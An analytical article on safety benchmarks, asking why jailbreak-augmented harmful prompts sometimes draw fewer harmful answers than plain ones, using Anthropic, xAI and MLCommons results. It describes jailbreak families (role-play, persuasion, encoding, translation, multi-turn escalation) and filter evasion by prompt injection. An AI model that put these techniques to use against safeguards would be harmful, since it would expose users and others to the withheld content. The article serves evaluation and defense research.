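# When adversarially augmented safety prompts turn out easier than plain ones

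## Plain and augmented safety prompts, and how they are scored

A safety benchmark for a language model is a list of prompts and a rule for scoring the responses. Many of these lists consist of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, a fraudulent email, or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls them "refusal benchmarks" because the only safe response is to decline. Testers send each prompt to the model and count how often it supplies what it should have withheld.

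Benchmark makers often produce the list in two forms, plain and augmented. Plain prompts state the harmful request directly, without disguising or justifying it. Augmented prompts are the same requests wrapped, reworded, translated or encoded to make refusal less likely. The plain prompt behind an augmented one is its seed, and a single seed can have several augmented versions. Most people know augmented prompts as jailbreaks, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defined as attempts to get an on-topic answer to a restricted prompt by submitting a modified version of it.

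Some models give fewer harmful answers to augmented prompts, which disguise the request, than to plain ones, even though the augmented form should be the harder test. This result can have several quite different causes, some of which have little to do with the model being safe.

### Why plain prompts are not enough

Plain sets tend to draw on a few well-known lists. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled three of them (HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT) and added 30 handwritten requests to fill gaps. Of the resulting 1,063 prompts, 183 were near-duplicates, and 875 remained after cleaning. Developers also know these lists, and models learn to refuse from similar examples.

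The scores are therefore close to the maximum. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanied the model in February 2026, Anthropic reported that 99.64% of responses to clearly violating requests were harmless, compared with 99.69% for the previous model. A difference of 0.05 percentage points is little evidence of which model is safer. Anthropic described its standard single-turn sets as saturated and built a harder experimental set, in which the harmful requests were less explicit and more obfuscated.

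The other reason to augment prompts is that people with bad intentions have little cause to state them openly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive operations. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that a model may refuse because it recognises familiar wording, without reliably understanding what the user wants. If so, a good score on plain prompts overstates its safety.

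### Families of augmentation

The simplest device is the template, a fixed text that can be wrapped around any seed. The best-known kind is role-play, which casts the model as a character or presents the request as part of a story, and leaves the seed's wording unchanged. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a draft benchmark from a non-profit association that develops shared tests for AI, attributes the success of most templates to the model's readiness to follow instructions. A convincing scenario or a command that claims higher priority uses that readiness to get around the model's safety training.

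In persuasion, the user justifies the request by claiming a professional need, citing an authority or pleading an emergency. *JailBound* (2026) groups persuasion with deception, as attempts to make the harmful output look necessary or consistent with the model's own goals.

Some augmentations change the style or dialect of the request. Galisai and colleagues, for example, used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as narrative, bureaucratic or theological texts. They then gave the tested model what looked like a scholarly interpretation task, whose full answer would contain the harmful material.

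Many safety mechanisms rely mainly on English data, so attackers who use translation favour languages in which models have seen little text. Encoding hides the words of a request behind a cipher, altered characters or computer code. *JailMeter* (2026) groups encoding, translation and disguise as "implicit" jailbreaks because the harmful purpose is never plainly visible. Obfuscation is the general word for altering a request to hide its wording or intent, and it covers euphemism as well as ciphers.

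An attacker can also spread the request over several turns of a conversation, either by starting harmlessly and escalating or by giving the model fragments to reassemble. Many common benchmarks leave out these multi-turn attacks. HarmBench and AILuminate, two of the most widely used, are single-turn by design (Cisco, 2026).

Any of these attacks can be static, meaning the tester fixes it before testing begins, or adaptive, meaning the attacker changes it in response to the tested model, for example by rewording a prompt after a refusal. Benchmarks tend to use static attacks because a fair comparison requires giving every model the same prompts. Testers can also use measures other than the success rate on a fixed list. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one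 reliably.

Researchers have not agreed on how to divide attacks into families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists seven, *JailBound* five, and Goel and colleagues three. Goel and colleagues left one of their three, attacks that a computer search optimises against a model, out of their test. Many attacks also combine several families. How attacks are grouped affects the scores, because an average over attacks depends on which attacks it includes. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that widely publicised styles crowd out less visible ones, so a benchmark may be overfitted to familiar patterns. They propose sorting attacks by how they manipulate the model, with exactly one category for each prompt, and sampling across the categories.

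### The construction of AIR-Bench 2024

AIR-Bench 2024, for example, derives 314 narrow risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Each category has its own seed prompts. One prompt, in a discrimination category, is a request for a customer loyalty programme that quietly excludes people whose surnames suggest a particular ethnicity.

The language model GPT-4o then wrote two augmented versions of each seed, one that puts the request into an uncommon dialect and one that backs it with an appeal to authority. Human reviewers checked the results and revised them where necessary. The benchmark includes each seed along with its two augmented versions, so the 5,694 prompts come from about 1,900 seeds, or roughly six per category. Both augmentations are mild by the standards of the jailbreak literature, since neither hides the request in a cipher or asks the model to play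 a character.

A blog post, *On Air-Bench 2024*, criticizes the dialect versions, which by its estimate make up about a third of the set. It describes them as caricatures, full of stock greetings and carefully placed apostrophes, and adds that the reviewers had backgrounds in AI safety and policy and did not speak the dialects. For a safety score, the more serious objection is that the dialects may not challenge the tested model at all. If a language model wrote them, language models can probably already handle them comfortably. The post proposes comparing refusals on each rewritten prompt with refusals on its seed, but it reports no results, so the objection remains a reasonable suspicion. It also concedes that an invented dialect could still serve as a rough test of general robustness.

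Comparing plain and augmented prompts always depends on intent preservation, which means that the augmented prompt must still ask for the same harmful thing as its seed prompt. If the rewriting has softened the request, a safe response to it doesn't show how the model would respond to the original.

### Three outcomes, two rates and a gap

A model can respond to a harmful prompt with a refusal, a harmful answer or a harmless answer. A harmful answer supplies the harmful content requested in the seed. In a harmless answer, the model doesn't refuse but provides nothing harmful, because it gives general safety advice, answers a different question or decodes the message incorrectly.

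The label comes from a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. Many judges also do not distinguish all three outcomes. Goel and colleagues used one that marks each response as violating or non-violating, so refusals and harmless answers both count as non-violating.

Suppose that a tester sends *N* prompts and gets *R* refusals, *B* harmless answers and *H* harmful answers, so that *R* + *B* + *H* = *N*. Then:

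- harmful-compliance rate = *H* / *N*
- safe rate = 1 − *H* / *N* = (*R* + *B*) / *N*
- augmentation gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate on augmented prompts

Papers about attacks call the harmful-compliance rate the attack success rate. Goel and colleagues call the augmentation gap the "Resilience Gap". A positive gap means augmentation made the test harder for the model, and a negative gap, or reversal, means the augmented set was easier.

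The subtraction makes sense only if both safe rates come from the same seeds, the same model and the same judge. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend a paired protocol, in which testers measure a model first on the seeds and then on the transformed versions.

Here is an invented example. A tester has 100 seeds and makes one augmented prompt from each.

| Outcome | Plain prompts | Augmented prompts |
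|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 65 |
| Harmless answer | 8 | 29 |
| Harmful answer | 12 | 6 |
| Harmful-compliance rate | 12% | 6% |
| Safe rate | 88% | 94% |

The augmentation gap is 88 − 94 = −6 percentage points, which is a reversal. Yet refusals fell from 80 on the plain prompts to 65 on the augmented ones. Harmful answers also fell, from 12 to 6. Both could fall because harmless answers rose from 8 to 29.

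The safe rate is the refusal rate plus the rate of harmless answers, so the gap equals the fall in refusals minus the rise in harmless answers. In the example, that is 15 − 21 = −6. A reversal therefore occurs whenever harmless answers rise by more than refusals fall, and it doesn't require any extra refusals.

With augmentation, this model's refusal rate fell from 80% to 65% while its safe rate rose. Both rates correctly describe the same 200 responses, but the refusal rate alone would suggest that augmentation weakened the model, and the safe rate alone that the model did better under attack. The choice of measure matters in practice because *On Air-Bench 2024* describes that benchmark's aim as measuring how often models refuse, while the MLCommons figures are safe rates.

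The totals also don't show how many seeds changed in each direction. If ten of the twelve seeds that drew harmful answers in plain form drew safe ones once augmented, and four other seeds went from safe to harmful, the augmented set would still yield 12 − 10 + 4 = 6 harmful answers and the gap would still be −6. But the augmented set would have exposed four failures that the plain test missed, so it would have been worth running even though it looked easier. Goel and colleagues propose counting the changes in each direction separately. They regard many changes in both directions as a sign that a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attack are largely independent.

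A model that refused everything would have a perfect safe rate on all of these measures. To catch this, testers need a second list of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, where any refusal counts as an over-refusal. Anthropic reports the two measures together, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it put over-refusal at 0.68% on its standard set.

### The expectation that a reversal breaks

The gap is usually expected to be positive or zero. A plain request contains every cue that it is harmful. Augmenting it removes some of those cues or adds reasons to comply, but leaves the harm unchanged. The augmented request should therefore be at least as hard for a model to refuse as the plain one.

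On average, the evidence supports this. Galisai and colleagues tested 31 frontier models and found a harmful-compliance rate of 3.84% on the original prompts and 55.14% on the rewritten ones, an augmentation gap of 51.3 points. Goel and colleagues ran publicly known attacks on 39 open-weight text models. The average safe rate dropped from 79.89% to 60.07%, and every model scored worse under attack.

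These are averages over many attacks, however, so they cannot show that each attack makes the test harder for each model. The argument for the expectation also assumes that the disguise is not itself a warning sign and that the model can still make out the request underneath. Either assumption could be wrong. Goel and colleagues mention both possibilities when they explain how to interpret a system that earns a better grade under attack than at baseline. The system may be good at detecting adversarial methods, or the prompts may have confused it into harmless output. A safe rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

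When a model scores better on augmented prompts than on plain ones, its developer may find that it has learned to spot certain disguises but still needs work on plain requests. Regulators should not treat a high score under attack as proof of control, because the model may not have understood the questions. If a benchmark maker has labelled the augmented set "hard", that label is wrong for this model, which found the plain set harder.

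## Published results in which the augmented prompts were easier

Anthropic, xAI and MLCommons have all published results in which disguised requests drew fewer harmful answers than plain ones. Most of these reversals are small, partly because a safe rate can't exceed 100%. Augmentation can therefore raise a model's score by no more than the share of plain requests that the model answered harmfully. A model that fails on 2% of plain requests can show a reversal of at most 2 percentage points, but a gap of up to 98 points in the usual direction. A higher failure rate on plain requests allows a larger reversal, even if the augmented prompts don't change.

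### Claude Opus 4.6 and its higher-difficulty test

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% on the higher-difficulty set of disguised requests that Anthropic built for it, compared with 99.64% on the plain requests. Anthropic reported some additional failures on the higher-difficulty set but called the differences marginal.

The plain figure, however, averages seven languages, while the higher-difficulty set is in English only. In English, Opus 4.6 scored 99.11% on the plain prompts and 99.18% on the higher-difficulty ones, so the harder set was easier by 0.07 points. The three older models in the same tables scored lower on the higher-difficulty set, as expected. Opus 4.5 fell from 99.48% to 99.28%, Sonnet 4.5 from 98.60% to 98.40%, and Haiku 4.5 from 99.00% to 98.62%.

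Even in English, the two sets differ in their underlying requests as well as their wording. People wrote the 6,000 prompts behind the plain test. Anthropic generated the harder prompts synthetically, 5,000 for each of 14 policy areas, and varied their style. In its published example, the rewritten request keeps the practical steps but no longer openly states a criminal purpose. A matched test would compare each synthetic original with its rewritten versions. Anthropic had such originals but published a single rate for the whole harder set.

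The sets also cover different subjects. Anthropic had recently added high-yield explosives to the plain test but not yet to the harder one. This probably doesn't explain the reversal. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 was more cautious about explosives than about other subjects when responding to harmless requests. If that caution extends to harmful requests, leaving explosives out should have lowered the score on the harder set, if it had any effect. Another possible explanation is that handwritten prompts find a model's weak spots better than synthetic ones do, whatever the style, but the published figures aren't enough to test this.

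In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers. On the harder set, this raised Opus 4.6's score slightly, from 99.11% to 99.25%, and lowered Haiku 4.5's from 99.05% to 98.19%. The plain English rates combine both modes. Haiku's score on the harder set without thinking is almost identical to its combined plain score of 99.00%, so the drop that seems to come from harder prompts may come mostly from the runs with thinking on.

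### Claude Mythos Preview and a new subject

The next reversal, with Claude Mythos Preview, was much larger. Anthropic reported a safe rate of 97.84% on plain requests in all languages (97.64% in English) and 99.14% on higher-difficulty requests. The higher-difficulty test was the same as before, except that it used 1,000 prompts per policy area instead of 5,000.

Anthropic also retested Opus 4.6 and tested Sonnet 4.6. Both of them reversed too, as these English-to-English figures show.

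| Model | Card with the results | Plain | Higher-difficulty | Augmentation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 99.00% | 98.62% | +0.38 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 98.60% | 98.40% | +0.20 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 99.48% | 99.28% | +0.20 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | −0.07 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 98.37% | 99.19% | −0.82 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 98.00% | 99.27% | −1.27 |
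| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 97.64% | 99.14% | −1.50 |

In the two rows for Opus 4.6, the score on the harder set barely changed between cards, from 99.18% to 99.19%, while the plain English score fell by 0.74 points. The reversal grew more than tenfold because Anthropic changed the plain test.

Anthropic had added a category on illegal and controlled substances, separated disordered eating from its test on suicide and self-harm, and merged two child-safety tests into one. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately to more than 25% of the substances prompts, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the difference between the two models' overall scores on the plain prompts almost entirely to this category, which the higher-difficulty set does not contain.

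A rough calculation suggests that one new category could account for the reversal. After the changes, the plain test appears to have 16 policy areas. If they are equally large, a failure rate of 25% in one of them adds 25 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.56 points to the overall failure rate. Mythos Preview's English failure rate was 2.36%, so the other 15 areas account for about 0.80 points. Within those 15 areas, the failure rate is therefore about 0.85% and the safe rate about 99.15%. The model scored 99.14% on the harder set, so the reversal disappears when the new category is removed.

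The same explanation works less well for Opus 4.6. A failure rate below 5% in one area of 16 adds at most 0.31 points, so removing it would still leave a reversal of about 0.6 points. The area could explain more only if Opus 4.6 handled it far worse in English than in other languages. For Sonnet 4.6, removing the area would eliminate the reversal only if the model had failed on roughly 21% of the English substance prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report its failure rate on them. Something else in the plain English set, perhaps its handwritten prompts or the routine updates Anthropic mentions, probably made it harder for these two models.

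Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversals of 0.82 to 1.50 points in the Mythos Preview card, but it could explain the 0.07-point reversal for Opus 4.6 in the earlier card. Anthropic publishes error bars for the all-language averages but not for English alone. If each language supplies a seventh of the responses, the English rates are uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction in the Mythos Preview card, and by about 0.2 points for Opus 4.6 in the earlier one.

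Thinking widened Mythos Preview's reversal from 0.95 to 1.66 points. Averaged over all languages, its safe rate fell from 98.33% without thinking to 97.35% with it on the plain prompts, but only from 99.28% to 99.01% on the harder set.

Anthropic built the harder test to make models fail again. But Mythos Preview had more failures on plain prompts about one new subject than on rewritten prompts about 14 old ones. The plain test had become easy partly because its subjects had become familiar.

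### Other languages, longer conversations and later Claude models

Anthropic runs its plain test in seven languages, so the same tables allow a rough check on translation as a form of augmentation. Opus 4.6 was least safe in English, with a rate of 99.11%, while its rates in the other six languages ranged from 99.61% (Russian) to 99.87% (Arabic). Opus 4.5 also did worst in English. Sonnet 4.5 showed the usual pattern, scoring best in English (98.60%) and worst in Korean (97.09%). Haiku 4.5 also scored best in English, tied with French.

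In the later test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 again did worst in English, while Mythos Preview did slightly worse in Chinese. So for several recent models, asking in another language made harmful answers less likely. Extra caution could be part of the reason, since Opus 4.6 also refused more harmless requests in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in English. But it can't be the whole reason, because Opus 4.6 gave safer responses to harmful requests in Russian than in English without being more inclined to refuse harmless ones. These results are limited evidence about translation attacks, because all seven languages are widely spoken and attackers favour languages that aren't. Anthropic doesn't state whether the prompts in each language are exact translations.

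In longer conversations, by contrast, models scored lower than on single requests. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.41% of single requests but responded appropriately throughout in only 64% (±14 points) of multi-turn conversations. Sonnet 4.6 went from 99.48% to 76%, and Mythos Preview from 99.58% to 94%. These pairs are even less well matched than the English sets. The multi-turn grader checks for delayed referrals to crisis services and how the model presents the role of AI, so a conversation can fail without containing anything as harmful as a bad single answer. Child-safety scores also fell, but by much less. Opus 4.6 scored 99.86% on single requests and 98% in conversations.

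By the end of May, Anthropic had stopped reporting higher-difficulty single-turn prompts under a separate heading. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists single-turn harmful requests, single-turn harmless requests and multi-turn tests. The headings are the same in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared in September and covers two configurations of one model. The headings don't show whether Anthropic dropped the harder prompts or mixed them into the standard set. If it mixed them in, readers can no longer tell from the combined score whether a failure came from a plain request or a disguised one.

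According to the September summary, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions in the system prompt (text that a developer places before a conversation) improved its handling of both kinds of request.

### Grok 4.1 and the meaning of 2%

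xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) appears to show a larger reversal than any of Anthropic's. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests in plain form and 2% after testers applied jailbreak templates. With thinking switched off, it answered 5% and 0%. The safe rate was thus 5 points higher with the templates in both configurations.

The plain requests come from an internal set of several thousand, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A separate model graded whether Grok assisted or refused. xAI ran the templates in two forms, labelled "user jailbreak" and "system jailbreak", presumably because the template was in the user's message in one and the system prompt in the other. Both forms gave the same rates.

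xAI says it measured whether jailbreaks cause the model to answer requests "it previously would have refused". Taken literally, that wording means the 2% may apply only to the 93% of requests that Grok refused in plain form, not to the full list. If so, the 7% and 2% are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of requests.

On this narrower reading, the templates produced harmful answers to 0.02 × 0.93 = 0.0186 of all requests, or about 1.9 points' worth of new failures. To get the total failure rate under attack, one also has to know what happened to the 7% that Grok had already answered. Call the share of those that it still answered with a template *q*. Then:

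harmful-compliance rate under attack = 0.07*q* + 0.0186

If Grok still answered all of them, *q* is 1 and the total is 8.9%. The templates would then have made the test 1.9 points harder, as one would expect. For the augmented prompts to be easier, the total must be below 7%, which requires *q* to be less than about 0.73. That means the templates would have to make more than a quarter of the attacks that had worked without them fail.

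That could happen, but the card contains no evidence about it. If xAI tested only the requests that Grok had refused, it never sent the others with a template, so *q* is unknown.

The layout of xAI's table supports the simpler reading. It lists the two jailbreak tests directly under the plain one and gives an answer rate for all three, which suggests that each rate is a share of the same list. The description of the method supports the narrower reading. The non-thinking version is the better candidate for a genuine reversal, because on the narrower reading the templates added almost nothing to the requests it answered. The augmented set would then be easier if the model refused even a small part of the 5% it had originally answered.

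Grok 4.1's plain and jailbreak tests may also differ in language. xAI disclosed that its earlier model cards had mistakenly covered only the English prompts, and it corrected the error for the plain test, but it does not state which languages the jailbreak test used. If that test was in English, the comparison has the same problem as Anthropic's headline figures, where a multilingual score appears next to an English one.

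The same card contains a clear result in the expected direction. xAI uses an input filter to block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The filter missed 3% of the biology requests in plain form and 20% after testers added adversarial text, which xAI calls prompt injection. Misses on chemistry rose from 0% to 12%. The augmentation gap was therefore +17 points for biology and +12 for chemistry, even though xAI had trained the filter partly on adversarial attacks generated with Grok.

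A plausible explanation for the contrast between the model and its filter is that confusion affects their results in opposite ways. A filter only has to recognise harmful requests, so a prompt that confuses it is likely to get through, whereas a model that loses track of a request may produce nothing useful to an attacker. The two sets of figures can't be combined into a score for the whole system, because a request that gets past the filter still has to get past the model, and the filter covers only certain subjects.

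The 2% jailbreak figure also doesn't show that Grok 4.1 had few problems with openly harmful requests. The thinking version answered 14% of the requests in AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. That was the model's highest published answer rate, and xAI ran the test without jailbreaks. The tasks differ from those in the chat test, so comparing the two rates doesn't measure the effect of augmentation.

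### Single tactics in MLCommons v0.5

The Claude and Grok results each come from one developer's private prompts. The two MLCommons benchmarks apply published attacks to the same seeds across many models, so readers can compare a model's average with its results on individual tactics.

In version 0.5, Goel and colleagues applied every tactic to each of 1,200 seeds. All 39 text models had lower average scores under attack, so the augmented prompts were not easier on average for any of them. Thirty-five models dropped at least one grade on a five-step scale, including six that dropped two, and the other four kept the same grade.

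The results for individual tactics are less uniform, and Goel and colleagues describe them confusingly. They write that all but one of the tactics led at least one model to give "fewer non-violating responses", and they cite the positive values in their chart as proof. But the chart's caption defines the change as the security score (the safe rate under attack) minus the safety score (the safe rate on plain prompts), so a positive value means the model gave *more* non-violating responses under attack.

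The caption must be right. Tactic 1 is the only tactic without a positive value, and Goel and colleagues name it as one of their two most effective. If positive values meant less safe responses, one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark would be the only one that made no model's responses less safe. The sentence makes sense if "fewer" is changed to "more". For every tactic except Tactic 1, at least one model gave safer responses to the augmented prompts than to the plain ones.

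This is good evidence that reversals occur across many kinds of tactic, but "at least one model" is a weak condition. The tactics are numbered up to at least 19, and 19 tactics tested on 39 models would give 741 pairs. The statement could be true even if only 18 of those pairs reversed. Some of the reversals could also be noise. A safe rate of around 80% on 1,200 prompts is uncertain by about two points either way, so a tactic with a negligible average effect, such as Tactic 19, will look slightly helpful on some models by chance.

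Every tactic except Tactic 19 cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points, so the same tactic could make one model much less safe and another slightly safer. Because Goel and colleagues weighted all tactics equally, the weak ones dilute the average.

In a small test of five models that accept images as well as text, one model had a better average under attack. The test used only two tactics. One lowered every model's safe rate, by between 3% and 20%, so the improvement must have come from the other. That second tactic always succeeded against one model and never succeeded against another, and the model it never broke is most likely the one that improved. When an average covers only two tactics, complete resistance to one can outweigh a loss on the other. A single tactic has far less influence on an average over 19.

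### Broad averages in MLCommons v1.0

A broad mix of tactics does not always make the test harder, although the version 0.5 results might suggest that it does. The next full benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), tested eight open-weight models with 264 seeds and reported results for 11 attacks. The average harmful-compliance rate rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. But three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave a smaller share of harmful answers across the attacks as a whole than on the plain seeds.

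The benchmark divides its models by size, and all three belong to the group of five larger models. GPT-OSS 120B, in the same group, had a gap of only 3.3 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the 19.8 points in version 0.5. If the benchmark's headline gap of 7.57 points is the simple average of all eight models, the five larger ones average (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5 points. This implies that the larger models as a group did no worse under attack than on plain prompts. The headline gap then comes entirely from the smaller models and describes neither group well.

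The difference between the groups calls for some caution, because the way the attacks were tuned could make them suit smaller and older models better than large new ones. Maple and colleagues tried different settings for each attack on three models and kept the settings that worked best. Two of the three models were small, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the benchmark also scored a version of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers acknowledge that this version's gap may be too large as a result.

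The choice of seeds also left room for reversals. Maple and colleagues first sent about 12,000 plain prompts to 12 models and kept only those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of them. Among these, they preferred prompts that most of the models had handled safely, and human reviewers made the final choice. This ensures that every seed can draw a harmful answer, which makes sense for a test of jailbreaks. It also excludes requests that every model refuses, for which an attack can only raise the failure rate. A random sample of plain prompts would probably have started with a lower failure rate, leaving less room for the augmented prompts to reduce it.

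Room for improvement on the plain prompts isn't enough by itself to make the augmented ones easier. The models in version 0.5 gave harmful answers to about 20% of the plain prompts, nearly twice the rate in version 1.0, yet none of the 39 text models did better on average under attack than on the plain prompts.

The three reversals are also uncertain because the plain test is small. With only 264 prompts, a failure rate of 11% could be off by nearly four points in either direction from sampling alone, and mistakes by the judge could add to that error. The published averages imply that the three negative gaps average roughly two points or more. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size for any one model, though three in a group of five would be more surprising. Maple and colleagues say that the negative gaps need further investigation, and their results don't distinguish between the possible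 causes.

The breakdown by type of attack shows how an average can end up so close to the plain rate. Role-play and template attacks drew harmful answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding, direct commands to override the rules, and two kinds of small changes to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%, only one to four points above the plain rate of 11.08%, even with the vulnerable smaller models included. On the more resistant models, some of these weaker attacks may well have drawn harmful answers less often than the plain prompts. MLCommons withholds the results for each model and attack type, so outsiders can't check this.

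The effect of attacks was closely related to each subject's plain failure rate, with higher plain rates tending to go with smaller increases. Violent crime had the lowest plain rate, 1.56%, and the largest increase, 15.11 points. Sexual content had the highest plain rate, 20.31%, and was the only subject where attacks reduced harmful answers, to 17.67%. Version 0.5 had shown a milder form of this tendency. Sexual content also had by far the lowest plain safe rate in that version, and attacks lowered it by only 6.41 points, compared with an average of 19.81.

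The reversal for sexual content rests on very little data. The 24 seeds and eight models produced 192 plain responses, of which 39 (20.31%) were harmful. Sampling error on that rate is almost six points either way, more than twice the size of the reversal. The broader relationship is better supported because it holds for most of the subjects and appears in both benchmarks. Under attack, the failure rates for all 11 subjects in version 1.0 lie within eight points of one another. The attacks largely erased the differences between subjects, so failure rates rose most for the subjects that models had refused most reliably in plain form.

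In MLCommons version 0.5, nearly every tactic produced a reversal on at least one model. A reversal across a broad mix of tactics is rarer, because the weak attacks have to outweigh the strong ones. It occurred in none of the 39 text models in version 0.5 and in three of the eight in version 1.0. Those three are large, recent models, and the testers used well-known attacks with settings chosen on older models. For such models, even a broad set of augmented prompts may be no harder than the plain requests it was built from.

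## How training on known templates teaches a model to refuse them

The attacks in MLCommons v1.0 were well known, and model developers read the same papers and forums as testers. Once a template is public, a developer can collect prompts that use it, generate many more, and train the model or a separate filter to refuse them. After this training, the template makes a refusal more likely instead of hiding the harmful request.

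This is probably the most natural explanation for a reversal, but confirming it requires testing harmless requests in the same wrapper.

### From one example to a patch

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) carried out the whole process for six kinds of attack, including ciphers, nested fictional scenarios and gradual escalation over several turns. They assumed that the developer had noticed one successful example of each. A language model summarised the strategy behind the example and then imitated it for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers then trained an input filter to tell these imitations apart from ordinary user queries.

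The filter cut the success rate of the six attacks more than 240-fold. It can't simply have memorised the harmful requests, because those in the test prompts were different from those in the training prompts. Peng and colleagues also tested variants of each attack that the filter hadn't been trained on, such as a different cipher. Success rates on these fell much less, but still more than 15-fold.

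They also built a cruder filter, which blocks any prompt that matches certain text patterns. A language model wrote the patterns and refined them until they caught the known attacks without blocking a fixed set of harmless prompts. Given one example of each attack, this filter cut the known attacks' success rates more than 15-fold. It lost much more of its effect on the variants than the trained filter did, as one would expect of a filter that reacts to particular words and formatting.

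Neither filter blocked many more harmless queries than before. However, those queries came from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which the compilers had removed inappropriate content. Presumably few of the queries used a jailbreak template. The training data also contained few harmless prompts in a wrapper, so nearly every wrapped prompt was harmful. A filter could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by the wrapper alone, and a test on ordinary queries wouldn't reveal this.

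A filter of this kind could produce a reversal without any change to the model behind it. If the filter blocks almost every wrapped prompt and lets plain ones through, nearly all of the product's harmful answers will be to plain prompts.

### How a wrapper becomes evidence of intent

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model which common medicines are dangerous in combination, and that 100 of them intend harm. Of these 100, 20 put the question into a well-known role-play template. Only 9 of the 900 harmless users do the same, perhaps out of curiosity. (All of these numbers are invented.)

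| | Plain question | Question in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Users who intend harm | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless users | 891 | 9 |
| Share who intend harm | 8% | 69% |

The template is 20 times as common among users who intend harm (20%) as among harmless users (1%). This figure is its likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly the template points to bad intent. Multiplying the original odds of harm by the likelihood ratio gives the odds once the template is known:

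odds of harm given the template = (100 / 900) × 20 = 20 / 9

Odds of 20 to 9 give a probability of 20/29, or about 69%. A model that refuses whenever harm is more likely than not would therefore answer the plain question and refuse the wrapped one, even though the underlying request is the same. If the benchmark's judge labels the plain answer harmful, this seed contributes to a reversal.

The same arithmetic explains why a new template often works. A more suspicious request might use wording that is 12 times as common among users who intend harm. In plain form, the odds of harm are 12 to 9, or 57%, and the model refuses. If a template disguises the wording, it might reduce that likelihood ratio from 12 to 3. A model with no experience of the template gets no evidence from the template itself, so the odds fall to 3 to 9, or 25%, and the model answers. Once training has given the template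 a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds rise to 60 to 9, or 87%, and the model refuses again.

Patching a template can thus close the usual gap on clearly suspicious requests and open a gap in the other direction on borderline ones. Training on labelled examples has an effect similar to this calculation, though models don't carry it out explicitly. The ratio a model learns comes from its training set, which may look nothing like the requests its real users send. If no harmless example in the training set uses the template, nothing in the data limits how strongly the model should react to it.

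### Role-play templates on an early Claude model

In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to Claude v1.3, first in plain form and then under a range of attacks. Four of the attacks were role-play templates popular on a website for sharing jailbreaks. The paper's text reports a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on Claude, but its detailed results show 0% for three of the templates and 9% (3 of the 32 requests) for the fourth. On GPT-4, the same four templates succeeded 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the time. When the researchers tried the most successful template on 317 other requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 86% of them and Claude refused them all.

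Wei and colleagues think Claude resisted role-play attacks because Anthropic had trained it specifically to refuse harmful role-play. They cite evidence of this training but couldn't inspect it themselves. Their other results fit this explanation, since Claude's resistance to role-play gave it little protection against other disguises. An attack that combined encoding with instructions about how to respond succeeded on 84% of the same 32 requests.

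The paper also tested one harmless question in each template as a control. GPT-4 answered it in all four role-play templates, while Claude failed to answer in two of them. The paper describes these failures as refusals, and Claude is unlikely to have misunderstood the question, since the templates are in ordinary English. The template alone seems to have triggered the refusal in those two cases.

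Claude answered the control question in the other two templates, so the paper's summary that it refused the control "under these roleplay attacks" is too broad. In one of those two, Claude had refused all 32 harmful requests, so it did distinguish harmful requests from a harmless one in the same template. A single control question per template isn't enough to show how reliably it did so.

Claude's results also contain no reversal, because it had refused all 32 plain requests and had no room to improve. GPT-4 had a very small reversal, with one harmful answer to the plain requests and none under the role-play template that never worked on it. But GPT-4 answered the harmless control in that template, so refusing everything in that template probably doesn't explain the difference, and a difference of one request out of 32 may not need an explanation.

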